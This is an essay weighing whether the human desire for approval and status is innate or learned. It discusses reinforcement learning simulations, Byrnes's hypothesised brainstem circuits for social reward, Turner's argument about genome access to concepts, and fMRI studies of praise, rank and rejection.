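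The same account can explain why people go on caring about approval that brings them nothing. If one compliment in ten leads to something useful, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten in a row will lead to nothing, so someone whose compliments had stopped being useful would take a long time to notice. Persistence is one of the signs of a primary reward, but for this reason it is weak evidence that approval is one.

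Skinner's account can also explain why people give up money for recognition. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler found that participants in five countries would sacrifice some monetary gain for status, in the form of applause. Applause may predict things that money can't easily buy, such as friendship, so people could choose it over money even if they valued it only for what it predicts. Money is a generalised reinforcer too, so the participants would in that case have exchanged one learned value for another.

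This account fits so many findings in adults that it is hard to test on them. But it also predicts that a child whose carers met all its needs without ever seeming pleased or displeased should grow up caring little whether people smile. If approval has an innate source as well, such a child should still find smiles somewhat rewarding.

### Status as control over the future

Cannell derives status from empowerment, his proposed innate reward for being able to affect what happens next. Suppose a woman can do any of four things, each with a different result. This gives her 2 bits of empowerment. If three colleagues respect her and each will do whichever of four things she asks, she can choose among 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 different outcomes, which is 8 bits. If the colleagues ignored her and did as they pleased, the outcomes would be just as varied, but she would have only 2 bits.

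On this account, a person can come to want respect by learning that respected people can get things done, which is true in any group, so she doesn't need a circuit for respect. The account also explains why status would matter to people who have plenty of food, since control is useful for almost any purpose.

Power should then be at least as attractive as prestige, because it produces obedience even from unwilling people. But Anderson and colleagues note that some people actively avoid power, while the desire for respect seems to be general. They suggest that prestige may be more stable than power, because people give respect willingly but form coalitions to depose powerful people they resent. Cannell could accept this explanation, since lasting control is worth more than control that provokes a revolt.

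The schoolchildren who don't ask questions are harder for Cannell to explain. They stay silent to protect their standing, and so give up information and skill that would increase their control over the future. The vice presidents also had little need for a third pen. Cannell would have to say that people learn a general rule about standing and then apply it where it doesn't help them. That is plausible, since people often apply learned rules too broadly, but an innate reward for standing would produce the same mistakes.

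### Status as a goal learned from others

A third possibility is that people want status because those around them do. This is close to Millidge's view of adult values in general, and to Juechems and Summerfield's idea of learned set points.

What earns respect depends on the group. A young man in a small-scale society may earn the most respect by improving his hunting, and a designer by having clever ideas. Torelli and colleagues, whose work Anderson and colleagues cite, found that people in the United States tried to win respect mainly by appearing competent, while people in Latin American countries put more weight on appearing warm. People also tend to overestimate their abilities in the areas their culture respects, such as leading in individualistic cultures and listening in collectivistic ones.

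This variation shows that people learn how to gain respect, but it doesn't show that they learn to want it. Cuisines differ as much as forms of prestige do, even though everyone is born able to feel hungry. The experiment with applause is better evidence for the cultural view, because how much money people gave up also depended on their country. Culture may therefore affect how much people want recognition as well as what they do to get it.

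Those who hold the cultural view have to explain why so many societies would teach people to want status, and why people still want it where they are taught the opposite. Many religions warn against seeking high rank, for example, but believers can still compete to be the humblest. One answer is that respect is useful in all societies because they share the conditions that make it so. Every child depends on other people for years and can learn early that those people's good opinion matters. The motive could therefore be nearly universal either because it is an innate reward or because everyone learns it.

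### What differences between people can show

In an online discussion of status, Byrnes proposed a rule for distinguishing innate drives from learned norms. He argued that when people within one culture differ in a habit or preference, this is often a sign of an innate drive, because if the habit were a robustly good idea, presumably they would all learn it. He takes differences between cultures as a sign that people have learned a local norm. He thinks status matters in every culture and that some people within each culture care about it more than others, so by his rule both observations point to an innate drive.

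Universality and variation can both be evidence for genes because they involve different comparisons. Hunger, for example, exists everywhere, but some people feel it more keenly than others. One reader was therefore wrong to accuse him of inconsistency for citing both.

The rule is less reliable, because neighbours differ in how much they love football or chess, and nobody supposes that there is a circuit for either. A simple answer to Byrnes's question in such cases is that a habit may be rewarding for some people and not for others. A talented or good-looking child wins admiration easily and has good reason to seek more of it. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people with little chance of high status may come to want it less to protect themselves. Since genes affect talent and looks, even a learned desire for status could be partly heritable.

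Differences between cultures can also mislead. People in a famine spend more time looking for food than people in a rich city, although both have the same innate hunger. The rule can also give conflicting answers about status. People in one country differ in how much they care about status, which counts as a sign that the drive is innate, but countries differ in how much their people will pay for applause, which counts as a sign that it is learned. Byrnes offered the rule as a tendency with exceptions, and both answers could be partly right.

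The same reader said that he felt no emotions about his own status. Byrnes replied that an innate circuit might calculate how much a thought implies high standing (X) and multiply it by an innate factor (F) to produce the motivation. Some people would have a high F, and the reader's might be close to zero. Innate drives generally seem to vary in this way, and Byrnes mentioned that dog breeds differ in how strongly food motivates them. But if a low F can explain any person's indifference, no single exception can count against the theory. Skinner could explain the reader's indifference equally well by a childhood in which approval made little difference.

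Byrnes made these arguments under an essay on status that he has since replaced, but the rule doesn't depend on the essay's details.

### How evolution can turn a means into a reward

People may want status for its own sake, even if they evolved to want it because it helped their ancestors get other things. Sex is similar, since people want it for its own sake although the desire evolved because sex leads to reproduction. All three derivations wrongly assume that if status is useful for getting other things, people must want it for those things.

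Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, demonstrated this with a simulation. Their artificial animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and these locations changed only between lives. The animal could move, eat or drink. Eating kept it from being hungry for one time step, and each step without hunger added one point to its fitness. Drinking added nothing directly, but the animal could not eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

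The animal began each life knowing nothing about the grid and learned by trial and error, guided by an innate reward function that depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions over lives of 75,000 steps and compared the fitness that each one produced. The best of them gave these rewards:

| State of the animal | Reward |
|---|---|
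| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry most of the time, so the first two rows mattered most. In those rows, thirst lowers the reward in its own right, even though fitness depended only on food. Many reward functions outperformed the best one based on food alone, and they all penalized thirst when the animal was hungry. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between the first two rows, and only a narrow range around it helped. Some functions kept the animal much less thirsty, but it then spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

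In this simulated world, water is only a means to food, but it is still a primary reward by every criterion used here, because the animal responds to it before learning what it is for. Respect could be a primary reward in people in the same way. If respected people generally ate better and had more surviving children over many generations, genes that made respect rewarding would have spread, and their carriers would want respect whether or not they had ever benefited from it. The simulation also suggests that a stronger innate reward is not always better. An innate reward for status could be weaker than the benefits of status would seem to justify, since a person who sought only admiration would neglect other needs.

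A second simulation bears on Skinner's account. The animal could find food only in closed boxes, and had to eat as soon as it opened one, before the food escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant than a closed one for a hungry animal, so it spent the first half of its life opening boxes and already knew how when food appeared. An animal rewarded only for eating started learning only then. Opening boxes cannot have been a conditioned reinforcer, since it had never led to food. A child who cared about admiration before it brought any benefit might similarly be practising for adult life.

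In Singh and colleagues' simulations, the innate reward function captured what was true in every life, such as the need for water, while learning captured what was true in only one, such as where the water was. This distinction also helps with the cultural view. Respect is useful in every human group, but the way to earn it differs. So if evolution supplied anything, we would expect it to be the desire for respect, with the ways of earning it, such as hunting or clever designs, left to learning.

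The simulation shows that evolution could favor an innate reward for a means to an end, but not that it did so for status. The simulated animal learned poorly and could not plan ahead, and with unlimited time it would have discovered the use of water by itself. People can learn what respect brings by watching others or hearing about it, so an innate reward for respect would save them less time. Singh and colleagues also gave the reward function direct information about whether the animal was thirsty, whereas no sense organ detects respect.

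## How innate circuits could make approval rewarding

A woman may use a glance, an invitation or a secondhand remark to infer that someone admires her, and this inference relies on concepts she has learned. If approval is a primary reward, some innate circuit must respond to the inference, even though her genes could not specify which neurons would represent it.

Byrnes calls this a "symbol grounding problem" in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), a later chapter of his series. His example is an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that she thinks he is stupid. His understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in his cortex that draws on what he has learned about Rita, politics and how people hint. That pattern has to trigger an innate reaction in the hypothalamus or brainstem. A learning algorithm could make the connection that genes cannot,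 but only if it received some signal of which thoughts should trigger the reaction, and that signal would also need explaining.

The connection must also be precise. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes compares hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks he is cute with hearing that Fang does. Both thoughts contain the same kinds of information, yet they could feel completely different. An innate circuit that responded to gossip in general could not produce that difference.

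### Turner's case against innate access to concepts

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues more broadly in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot build circuits to detect certain thoughts. He compares evolution with programmers who want an AI to value trees. To write a rule that counts the trees in the AI's world model, they would need to know where in the network the concept of a tree will form and how it will be encoded, but they don't know this before training. Turner concludes that, for the same reason, genes cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and then produces fear. He thinks such a circuit also couldn't detect the thought that someone has higher status than oneself.

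He accepts that genes can connect a circuit to the senses. For example, a detector for cute faces could take its input from the retina, where the cells are in predictable places. He therefore expects the innate machinery behind human values to be fairly simple.

Turner doubts that genes direct a connection to the place in the brain where the concept of a person forms. Genes could do this if the concept formed in roughly the same place in everyone, at some fixed position relative to the areas that detect edges and shapes. But the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas, so the connection would not reach the concept, and blind people would lose whatever concern for others depended on it.

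One reader suggested that genes might pick out a concept by example. An innate circuit could store something like a few crude pictures of trees and, once the brain had matured, connect to whichever neurons responded to them most strongly. Turner did not rule this out, but thought such schemes usually fail in practice. During 2022 his estimate of the chance that genes pick out several such mental events rose from 4 per cent to 8, then fell to 3. He raised it to 30 per cent in October 2024 because a new technique, gradient routing, seemed to give programmers rough control over where an artificial network stores what it learns.

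The essay accompanied "shard theory", an account of human values that Turner developed mostly with Quintin Pope. *The heritability of human values* criticises that theory using behaviour genetics. But heritable differences in how much people want status would not refute the argument about access, because a gene could make someone care more about status by making her more excitable in general, without building any circuit that detects thoughts about status.

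A later review of Turner's essay argued that he had overlooked the body. Circuits that control the body evolved long before the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body. On this view, the cortex's concepts are already tied to older reactions, which is why the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. The weapon example isn't such evidence, since people could have learned to associate weapons with harm. To explain approval this way, the reviewer would also have to say which bodily signal marks the moment of being liked.

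### Why approval would have to bring reward at once

Byrnes thinks there must be a solution, because he doubts that approval could motivate people as it does unless it caused reward almost immediately. He argued for this in May 2025 from how he thinks the brain assigns credit, meaning how it works out which thoughts and actions led to a reward. The argument has three premises:

- If a person wants to do something, then either it has regularly come a second or so before primary reward, and still does, or the person is consciously thinking of a further goal, like someone going upstairs to get a sweater.
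- People want to feel liked and admired.
- When they do, they are not explicitly thinking about the long-term benefits of social status.

If all three are true, feeling liked or admired must lead to immediate primary reward.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives some support for the last premise. He says he would be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure government official does, even if the official could do more for him. He also thinks parents will agree that children crave admiration from a very young age, in situations where it makes no obvious difference to their lives. Skinner could answer that both children and adults may have learned that approval usually leads to other rewards, and are applying that lesson in cases where it doesn't.

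The premise about credit is the most contentious, because it nearly rules out learned values that form slowly and without conscious thought. How far back learning can carry value depends on how steeply the brain discounts delay. If γ is 0.9 per second, a favour that comes a minute after a smile adds less than 0.2 per cent of its worth to the smile, so later favours could hardly teach anyone to want smiles. But if γ is 0.9 per hour, a dinner six hours later still adds 53 per cent of its worth. Money also poses a problem for the premise, because a child may be delighted to find a banknote before she has thought of anything to buy. Byrnes could reply that the thought of buying something passes too quickly for her to notice, but thoughts about the benefits of status might then pass unnoticed too.

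Even if all the premises are true, the reward may come from something other than approval. For example, a mother often smiles just before she picks up her baby, and touch may be innately rewarding. Touch is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Byrnes's argument requires the connection to continue into adulthood, and people pick up adults much less often. But a friendly voice or shared laughter might be. The argument therefore shows, at most, that something innately rewarding happens at about the time a person feels liked.

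### Byrnes's proposed circuit

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes a circuit that could make approval rewarding using only signs that another person is there and a rough estimate of how that person feels. The circuit would not have to find the concept of approval.

Byrnes's proposal begins with innate detectors for other people. He thinks the human brainstem responds to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. Nearly all animals have innate behaviors toward their own species, such as mating, fighting and caring for young, so he is confident that they have such detectors. The visual detectors probably respond to fairly simple patterns of shape and movement and make plenty of mistakes. He proposes that all the detectors switch on a shared signal, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species).

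A face detector can't respond to a friend in another city, so the circuit also needs short-term predictors. Each one takes activity from the world model as input and corrects itself when its output differs from the innate circuit's signal. Over many meetings with a friend, a predictor learns to associate the friend's name, voice and handwriting with the flag. Its output can then switch on the flag even when the friend is absent.

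Geese may provide a simpler example of a crude detector training a more precise one. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, usually its mother, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that an innate detector, crude enough for a boot or a box to trigger it, trains a predictor to recognize whatever is in view, and that the predictor stops learning when this period ends. Genes determine where the predictor sends its output, but they don't have to specify what the mother looks like. Byrnes offers this as an exercise in designing such circuits and says he knows little about geese.

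Predictors would learn the wrong associations if they learned while a person was thinking about something other than what triggered the reaction. Byrnes imagines daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of his view. If a predictor learned from his thoughts at that instant, he would come to react to Taylor Swift as he does to spiders. He therefore proposes that the brainstem first forces his attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while he is attending to what he sees. This would let the brainstem influence which thoughts the predictor connects with a reaction, without being able to interpret those thoughts.

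The brain then uses the same control of attention to estimate what someone else is feeling. Normally, a person's concepts of stress or pleasure have to agree with the signals from her own body. Byrnes proposes that noticing another person cuts off attention to those signals for a fraction of a second, so the concepts can match the other person's state instead. If an employee looks up and sees that her boss, Zoe, is stressed, her concept of stress becomes active even if she is calm. A predictor that has learned from her own body to associate this concept with real stress then signals stress to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Innate circuits there can already represent stress, though not admiration.

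Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. The predictor must not learn during the simulation. Otherwise it would learn that Zoe's stress does not come with stress in the employee's own body, and would gradually stop responding to Zoe's stress. The employee also needs a separate predictor for her own reaction to Zoe. If Zoe is a tyrant, seeing her will make the employee tense even when Zoe seems relaxed, and having two predictors lets the brain register both Zoe's calm and the employee's tension.

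Only feelings can pass through the circuit in this way. The employee can imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but people have no innate reaction to saxophones, so the hypothalamus can't use that information. The simulation differs from empathy in the usual sense, which takes longer and often requires effort. The simulation can lead to cruelty as easily as to kindness.

Whether another person's feelings cause reward or punishment depends on what Byrnes calls the "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter. If the other person registers as a friend, her pleasure causes reward and her displeasure causes punishment. If she registers as an enemy, the effects are reversed. Byrnes leaves open how the brain sets this parameter, but thinks many innate circuits probably contribute. One might shift a person towards "friend" when thoughts of that person coincide with something good, such as a meal.

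Arousal, the state of alertness that makes the heart race, then scales the result. Byrnes feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but he reacts more strongly to his boss's moods because more depends on them. He proposes that arousal jumps briefly when we recognise someone, and that this jump reflects how much is at stake.

A simple product gives an idea of how these parts combine:

reward = friendliness × arousal × perceived pleasure

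Friendliness and perceived pleasure run from −1 to 1, and arousal runs from 0 to 1.

| Other person | Friendliness | Arousal | Perceived pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, pleased | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Neighbour, pleased | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rival, pleased | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Boss, displeased | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Rival, displeased | −0.5 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.4 |

The numbers are invented, and the product simplifies Byrnes's diagrams. For example, it leaves out his suggestion that very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself. But it does illustrate why he attributes sociopathy to low arousal. If arousal were 0.05, the boss's pleasure would be worth only 0.025. Hunger would feel as strong as ever, because Byrnes thinks arousal does not multiply most other drives.

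### How sympathy becomes a wish to be liked

The circuit makes a friend's pleasure rewarding whatever its cause. This would explain sympathy, but not why people want their friends to be pleased with them. Byrnes proposes that a person's circuit responds most strongly when the friend is paying attention to that person.

His main example is eye contact. He thinks the brainstem has a detector for it, as it does for voices and faces. A person whose voice or walk triggers a detector may not know we exist, but a person who makes eye contact with us is almost certainly thinking about us. Eye contact also raises arousal. The strongest rewards should therefore come when someone looks pleased while thinking about us, so we learn to want that. The same thing happens when someone in sunglasses turns to face us, or comes up and says "hey". Detectors for another animal's attention probably evolved long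 ago, since a mouse should stop hiding and run once a fox notices it.

Suppose a man notices his friend looking pleased 20 times a day. On 18 of them she is looking at him, and the formula gives each a value of 0.4 units of reward, as with the boss. On the other two she is talking to somebody else, and each is worth 0.1. He gets 7.2 units a day from her pleasure when she is looking at him and 0.2 when she isn't, so he will learn mainly to want her approval. If she looked at him on only four of the 20 occasions, he would get 1.6 units in each situation, and her general happiness would matter to him as much as her opinion of him.

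Byrnes uses this to explain why some people seem to have much more compassion than desire for admiration, or the reverse, although both come from one circuit. He suggests that many autistic people react strongly to someone at the edge of their vision but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. They would then have few chances to learn to want approval through this circuit. He also predicts that people with low arousal responses will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this.

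Turner's point about blindness also applies here. People born blind cannot learn from seeing someone meet their eyes. If their desire to be liked is as strong as sighted people's, they must be able to learn from a voice addressing them or a hand on the arm instead.

Byrnes used to think people most want the approval of those they admire. He now thinks it depends on how important their interactions with someone seem to them. A person can react strongly to the approval of a boss she only mildly likes. Byrnes's nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of a four-year-old who idolised him.

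One weakness of the mechanism is that eye contact shows whom a person is thinking about, but not what has pleased her. A colleague who has just won a prize may beam at everyone she meets, and the circuit would make this rewarding for all of them. Byrnes accepts a version of this point: he thinks that if he brings Zoe good news, the reward comes from her happiness at that moment rather than from the prospect that she will like him more. He considers the distinction minor because people would behave in much the same way in either case. But it matters to whether status is a primary reward, because the circuit does not measure rank. In Byrnes's account, people find the pleasure of those around them rewarding, learn to want their approval, and seek prestige as a result.

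Dominance would need a separate circuit of similar design that responds to another person's apparent fear or submission rather than their pleasure. Byrnes thinks evolution would have favoured this circuit because an animal whose rivals submit gets food and mates without a fight. He noticed that it might misfire when a bully threatens both a person and their friend, and the friend cowers. He suggests that the person's own fear could switch the circuit off.

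### Four kinds of reward from one circuit

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the rewards from this circuit by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about me | The other person is not thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | **Approval Reward:** I want my friends to like me and be impressed by me | **Sympathy Reward:** I want my friends to be happy |
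| Enemy | **Provocation Reward:** I want to pick fights with my enemies | **Schadenfreude Reward:** I want my enemies to suffer |

These four names refer to loose clusters, not to separate innate drives. Byrnes imagines listing all the thoughts and situations in which the circuit produces reward during someone's life, and then grouping them. Approval Reward is one of the resulting clusters. If each circuit, together with its triggers, counts as one innate reward, then the four together count as one.

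A reader raised several cases that don't seem to fit the table. People can envy a friend who wins an award, admire a rival, or feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes replied that envy is probably not a specifically social reaction. Seeing Sally drink juice can frustrate someone who has none, but so can finding no juice in a lunch bag that usually contains it. He thinks people with mixed feelings about a rival switch quickly between attitudes. For example, someone may see Genghis Khan as an enemy when thinking of the people he killed, and as a friend a second later when thinking of his talent as a leader.

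The reader found these answers sensible but couldn't tell whether they came from one consistent model. This concern is serious because a parameter that can change sign within a second could fit almost any mixture of feelings. Byrnes said he was aware of the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, and that much of his reply was early speculation.

### Rewards from thought alone

Suppose an important person makes a confusing remark, and an hour later the listener realises it was a compliment. Byrnes says in *Social drives 1* that the listener gets a reward at that moment, purely from thinking. He attributes this to "generalization upstream of the reward signals".

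If the brain generalised only downstream of reward, the memory's resemblance to a real compliment would affect only its learned value, V. The memory might seem good at first, but no reward signal, r, would follow. If each recollection halved the memory's appeal, as each silent bell did in the snack example, about 3 per cent of that appeal would remain after five recollections. Upstream generalisation happens inside the reward function. A learned prediction switches on the innate circuit, as with the spider that has gone out of sight, and the circuit produces a real r. The pleasure therefore need not fade just because nobody repeats the compliment.

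Byrnes believes that people use this mechanism constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day for a typical person, and mostly without noticing. For example, someone wearing jeans that her friends like can get a small reward by briefly imagining how they would see her. He thinks the resulting feeling is sometimes called pride. When somebody important to him praises one of his essays, he wants to reread it at once, and he suspects that as he rereads it he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

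If this is right, even comfortable people who spend the day alone receive more than a little primary reward, contrary to Millidge's claim. But the figure of 10,000 is a guess. The mechanism also brings Byrnes closer to Millidge, who proposed that the cortex can generate "pseudo-primary rewards" for abstract concepts. Both think that a thought can cause a reward signal, but Byrnes thinks it has to do so by activating a reaction that an innate circuit already produces. In Byrnes's account, a culture could make honesty rewarding because honest people win approval, but it could not attach reward to honesty directly.

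The mechanism would also help explain why people may feel bad about breaking a rule even when they are sure nobody will find out. Byrnes compares them to someone who feels anxious sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, despite knowing it can't escape. He thinks the effect may be small, and that people will still sometimes break rules when they are confident of getting away with it.

### What is still hypothetical

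The key groups of neurons in Byrnes's account are hypothetical. He guesses that the flag for other people is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where several small cell groups take part in social behaviour. He expects the friend-or-enemy parameter to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. As far as he knows, nobody has discovered these groups. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he is very confident about the innate detectors and short-term predictors, feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the read-out of feelings, and regards the specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best.

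Even animals that help one another may not be using such a circuit. Byrnes notes that rats will free a trapped companion they feel friendly towards, but that they might do so simply because they find happy squeaks rewarding.

Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments could test the theory. The reader who raised the mixed cases suggested recording people's brow and cheek muscles while drawing their attention to the admirable and blameworthy sides of the same person. If attitudes alternate, frowning and smiling should alternate too. Byrnes replied that activity in both sets of muscles at once would not refute him, because the attitudes might switch too fast for the recording to separate them. He could also explain either possible result of a study of stage fright, so neither would support the theory. If people who looked at the audience's eyes were more nervous, eye contact might be causing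 the fear, and if they were less nervous, the frightened people might be looking away.

Tracing neurons would be more informative. Byrnes suggests finding one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, mapping where it sends signals, and studying each target as a candidate for the flag. A complete map of a brain's connections would speed this up. This work could show whether the flag exists, but researchers would still have to show that it leads to reward when someone else is pleased.

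### Whether a learned trigger can cause primary reward

Another reader doubted that feeling liked brings primary reward, if that means reward the brainstem triggers without relying on a learned predictor. Byrnes replied that he uses the term more broadly. In his usage, a learned predictor can help cause primary reward by setting off an innate reaction such as disgust or arousal. The one exception is the predictor of valence, or overall value, which corresponds to V. Without that exception, every learned value would count as a primary reward, including the value of the bell.

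This is a reasonable definition, but it makes the argument from credit assignment less useful. If touch is innately rewarding and smiles usually come just before it, a predictor could learn to trigger the innate reaction to touch as soon as someone smiles. The smile would then bring primary reward by Byrnes's definition, even though touch would be the only innate source and Skinner would be largely right about approval. To rule this out, Byrnes needs evidence for his specific circuit, in which an innate rule turns another person's pleasure into reward.

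The circuit also comes close to relying on the kind of predictor Byrnes excludes. Its predictor of another person's pleasure learned from one's own pleasure, which he describes as closely related to valence. He could answer that the predictor's output is not itself a reward, because the innate circuit first combines it with the friend-or-enemy parameter, which can turn someone else's pleasure into a punishment.

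### Whether approval can explain norm enforcement

If the people someone admires value honesty, Approval Reward gives her a reason to be honest. A third reader accepted this but doubted it could explain why people punish others for being dishonest. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and they would have learned to read it that way only by seeing people punish what they dislike. If nobody had ever punished anyone, the desire for approval could not lead anyone to start. The reader thought sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing unfashionable clothes.

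Byrnes answered with an account in two stages. In his example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to choose one. Beth's push for sushi threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy, gets angry and wants to punish her, without approval playing any part. Everyone sees quarrels like this and learns that people get angry at anyone whose actions they consider bad.

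People can then use that pattern to win approval. Carol admires Doris, who likes baggy jeans. If Carol is nasty to Ella for wearing tight ones, Doris will infer that Carol strongly favours baggy jeans, and Carol finds it rewarding to think of Doris inferring this. Carol may work herself up into real anger at Ella, although Byrnes thinks she could also just act angry.

The reply explains how people come to enforce harmless norms, with the concession that approval alone could not have started the practice. The anger comes from the circuit's response to enemies. Byrnes admits he has not worked out in detail how a conflict over dinner turns a sister into an enemy, and the reader found the model plausible only if he works this out.

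## What experiments show about social reward

Most human experiments on approval record activity in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that is the main target of midbrain dopamine neurons. A response there to praise could mean either that praise is innately rewarding or that people have learned to value it. Winning money activates the same regions as praise, even though money's value is entirely learned.

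Approval might be innately rewarding, or all its value might be learned. An experiment can help decide between these accounts only if they predict different results. Both predict that praise will activate the striatum. If that result is 95 per cent likely under each account, observing it doesn't change the odds between them.

The striatum also responds to money people have not yet received. Izuma (2009) describes an experiment in which activity in one striatal area rose with the amount people might win and fell with the amount they might lose. Some researchers classify praise, like money, as a secondary reward. *Reward Network Activations of Win Versus Loss in a Monetary Gambling Task* lists appreciation alongside money and tokens, but also notes that primary and secondary rewards may evoke similar responses, in which case a brain scan could not have justified the classification.

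Another difficulty is that the usual method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measures changes in blood oxygen and doesn't measure dopamine directly. These changes follow the activity of many thousands of neurons at once.

### Praise, money and rank in the scanner

The best-known comparison of praise with money is *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, by Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008). They scanned 19 people, who won money in one part of the experiment and read descriptions of themselves that they believed came from strangers in another. Learning that they had a good reputation strongly activated the striatum, in areas that overlapped with those activated by money. In *For Love or Money*, a commentary in the same issue of the journal, Saxe and Haushofer (2008) described this as a common signal of reward.

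Overlapping activity on a scan doesn't show that the same neurons are responding, since different sets of neurons can lie side by side. To look more closely, Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, reanalyzed the 2008 scans and compared the fine patterns of activity within the striatum. In parts of it, the patterns for praise and money were similar. This makes a shared code more likely, but it isn't evidence for either side of the dispute, because a brain that had learned to value praise for the good things it leads to would likely also represent it similarly to money.

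Other studies separate expecting a reward from receiving it. *Love Is Analogous to Money in Human Brain* (Gu et al., 2019) pooled many experiments on expectation and found that waiting for a social reward and waiting for money both engaged the ventral tegmental area and the ventral striatum. Expectation is predicted reward almost by definition, so a shared response at this stage doesn't show how the brain responds when the social reward arrives. In a more recent experiment, *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, expecting any of the rewards activated the dorsal (upper) striatum, while receiving them mainly activated areas towards the back of the brain, including some that process images. The researchers suggest that these areas may respond to the reward value of what people see, but the areas could also be responding to the pictures themselves.

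The same problem affects research on rank. Zink, Tong and colleagues (2008), in *Know Your Place*, had 72 people play a computer game for money inside a scanner. The researchers gave each participant a rank, supposedly based on skill, and showed them the pictures and scores of one better and one worse player. In fact, the computer simulated both players, and the researchers had fixed the results in advance. The participants knew the others' scores could not affect their own winnings, and had been told to ignore them.

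The players evidently didn't manage to ignore rank. According to NIMH's *Human Brain Appears "Hard-Wired" for Hierarchy* (2008), a press release from the institute where Zink worked, the ventral striatum responded as much to a possible change of rank as to winning money. Rank brought no money, so the response was not simply to a larger payment. But the players were adults who had spent years in schools and workplaces where rank brings many benefits, and they may have applied what they had learned there to a game where it made no difference.

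The direction of the response is also a problem, because a reward signal should go up when rank may rise and down when it may fall. The press release groups the two cases together and describes the ventral striatum as the area that signals an event's importance. Such an area would respond to a possible loss of rank as well as a possible gain. "Hard-wired" is also the wrong description, because the experiment did not look at how the response develops.

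Players who felt happiest at the top of an unstable hierarchy also responded most strongly, in brain regions associated with emotional pain, when a result threatened their position. This is further evidence against a fixed set point for rank.

In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum*, pairs of people did the same estimation task for money in neighbouring scanners, and the response in one person's ventral striatum depended on what the other was paid. An innate reward for doing better than others would explain this, but so would an ordinary prediction error. Someone who gets 60 euros and sees a partner get 120 for the same answer may conclude that 120 was the normal payment, which makes 60 worse than expected. Relative pay is also a poor measure of status, because a person in the experiment could be paid more without being respected more.

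*The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a review that maps many such findings, concludes that they are consistent with the striatum responding to social behaviour in general, and that further experiments are needed to assign parts of it to particular types of social reward. On this evidence, a scan could not distinguish a reward for approval from a reward for rank, let alone show which was innate.

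### Rejection and physical pain

Brain scans of punishment might be less ambiguous than scans of reward. Burns are innately punishing, and several researchers have argued that social rejection uses the brain's older system for physical pain. If it does, the pain of disapproval might have an innate source. The main evidence was that rejection and physical pain activate the same regions, such as the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

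Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, examined this overlap more closely. They recruited 60 people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up and still felt intensely rejected. On some trials, participants looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about the break-up, or looked at a photograph of a friend and thought about a good time together. On others, they felt a painfully hot or a warm stimulus on the forearm. They rated thinking about the break-up and the painful heat as about equally unpleasant.

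The researchers then trained one computer program to recognise the pattern of brain activity during pain and another to recognise the pattern during rejection. They tested both programs on people whose scans had not been used in training, a test on which guessing would be right half the time.

| Program trained to recognise | Painful heat or warmth? | Former partner or friend? |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 92% correct | 59% correct |
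| Rejection | 59% correct | 80% correct |

Neither program did significantly better than chance on the other experience. The two patterns were also unrelated within the cingulate region that both experiences activate. The team withdrew its interpretation from an earlier paper on 40 of the same people, which had taken the shared activity to mean a shared representation. The result also casts doubt on the claim that losing rank in Zink's game activated circuits of "emotional pain", because knowing which region is active isn't enough to know what its neurons are doing.

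The programs did find similar patterns for pain and rejection in a few places, including parts of the striatum. Woo and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because fMRI blurs the activity of neighbouring neurons, so activity in different neurons can look alike on a scan. Patterns that look different must still come from different neural activity. The warning about similar patterns also applies to those for praise and money.

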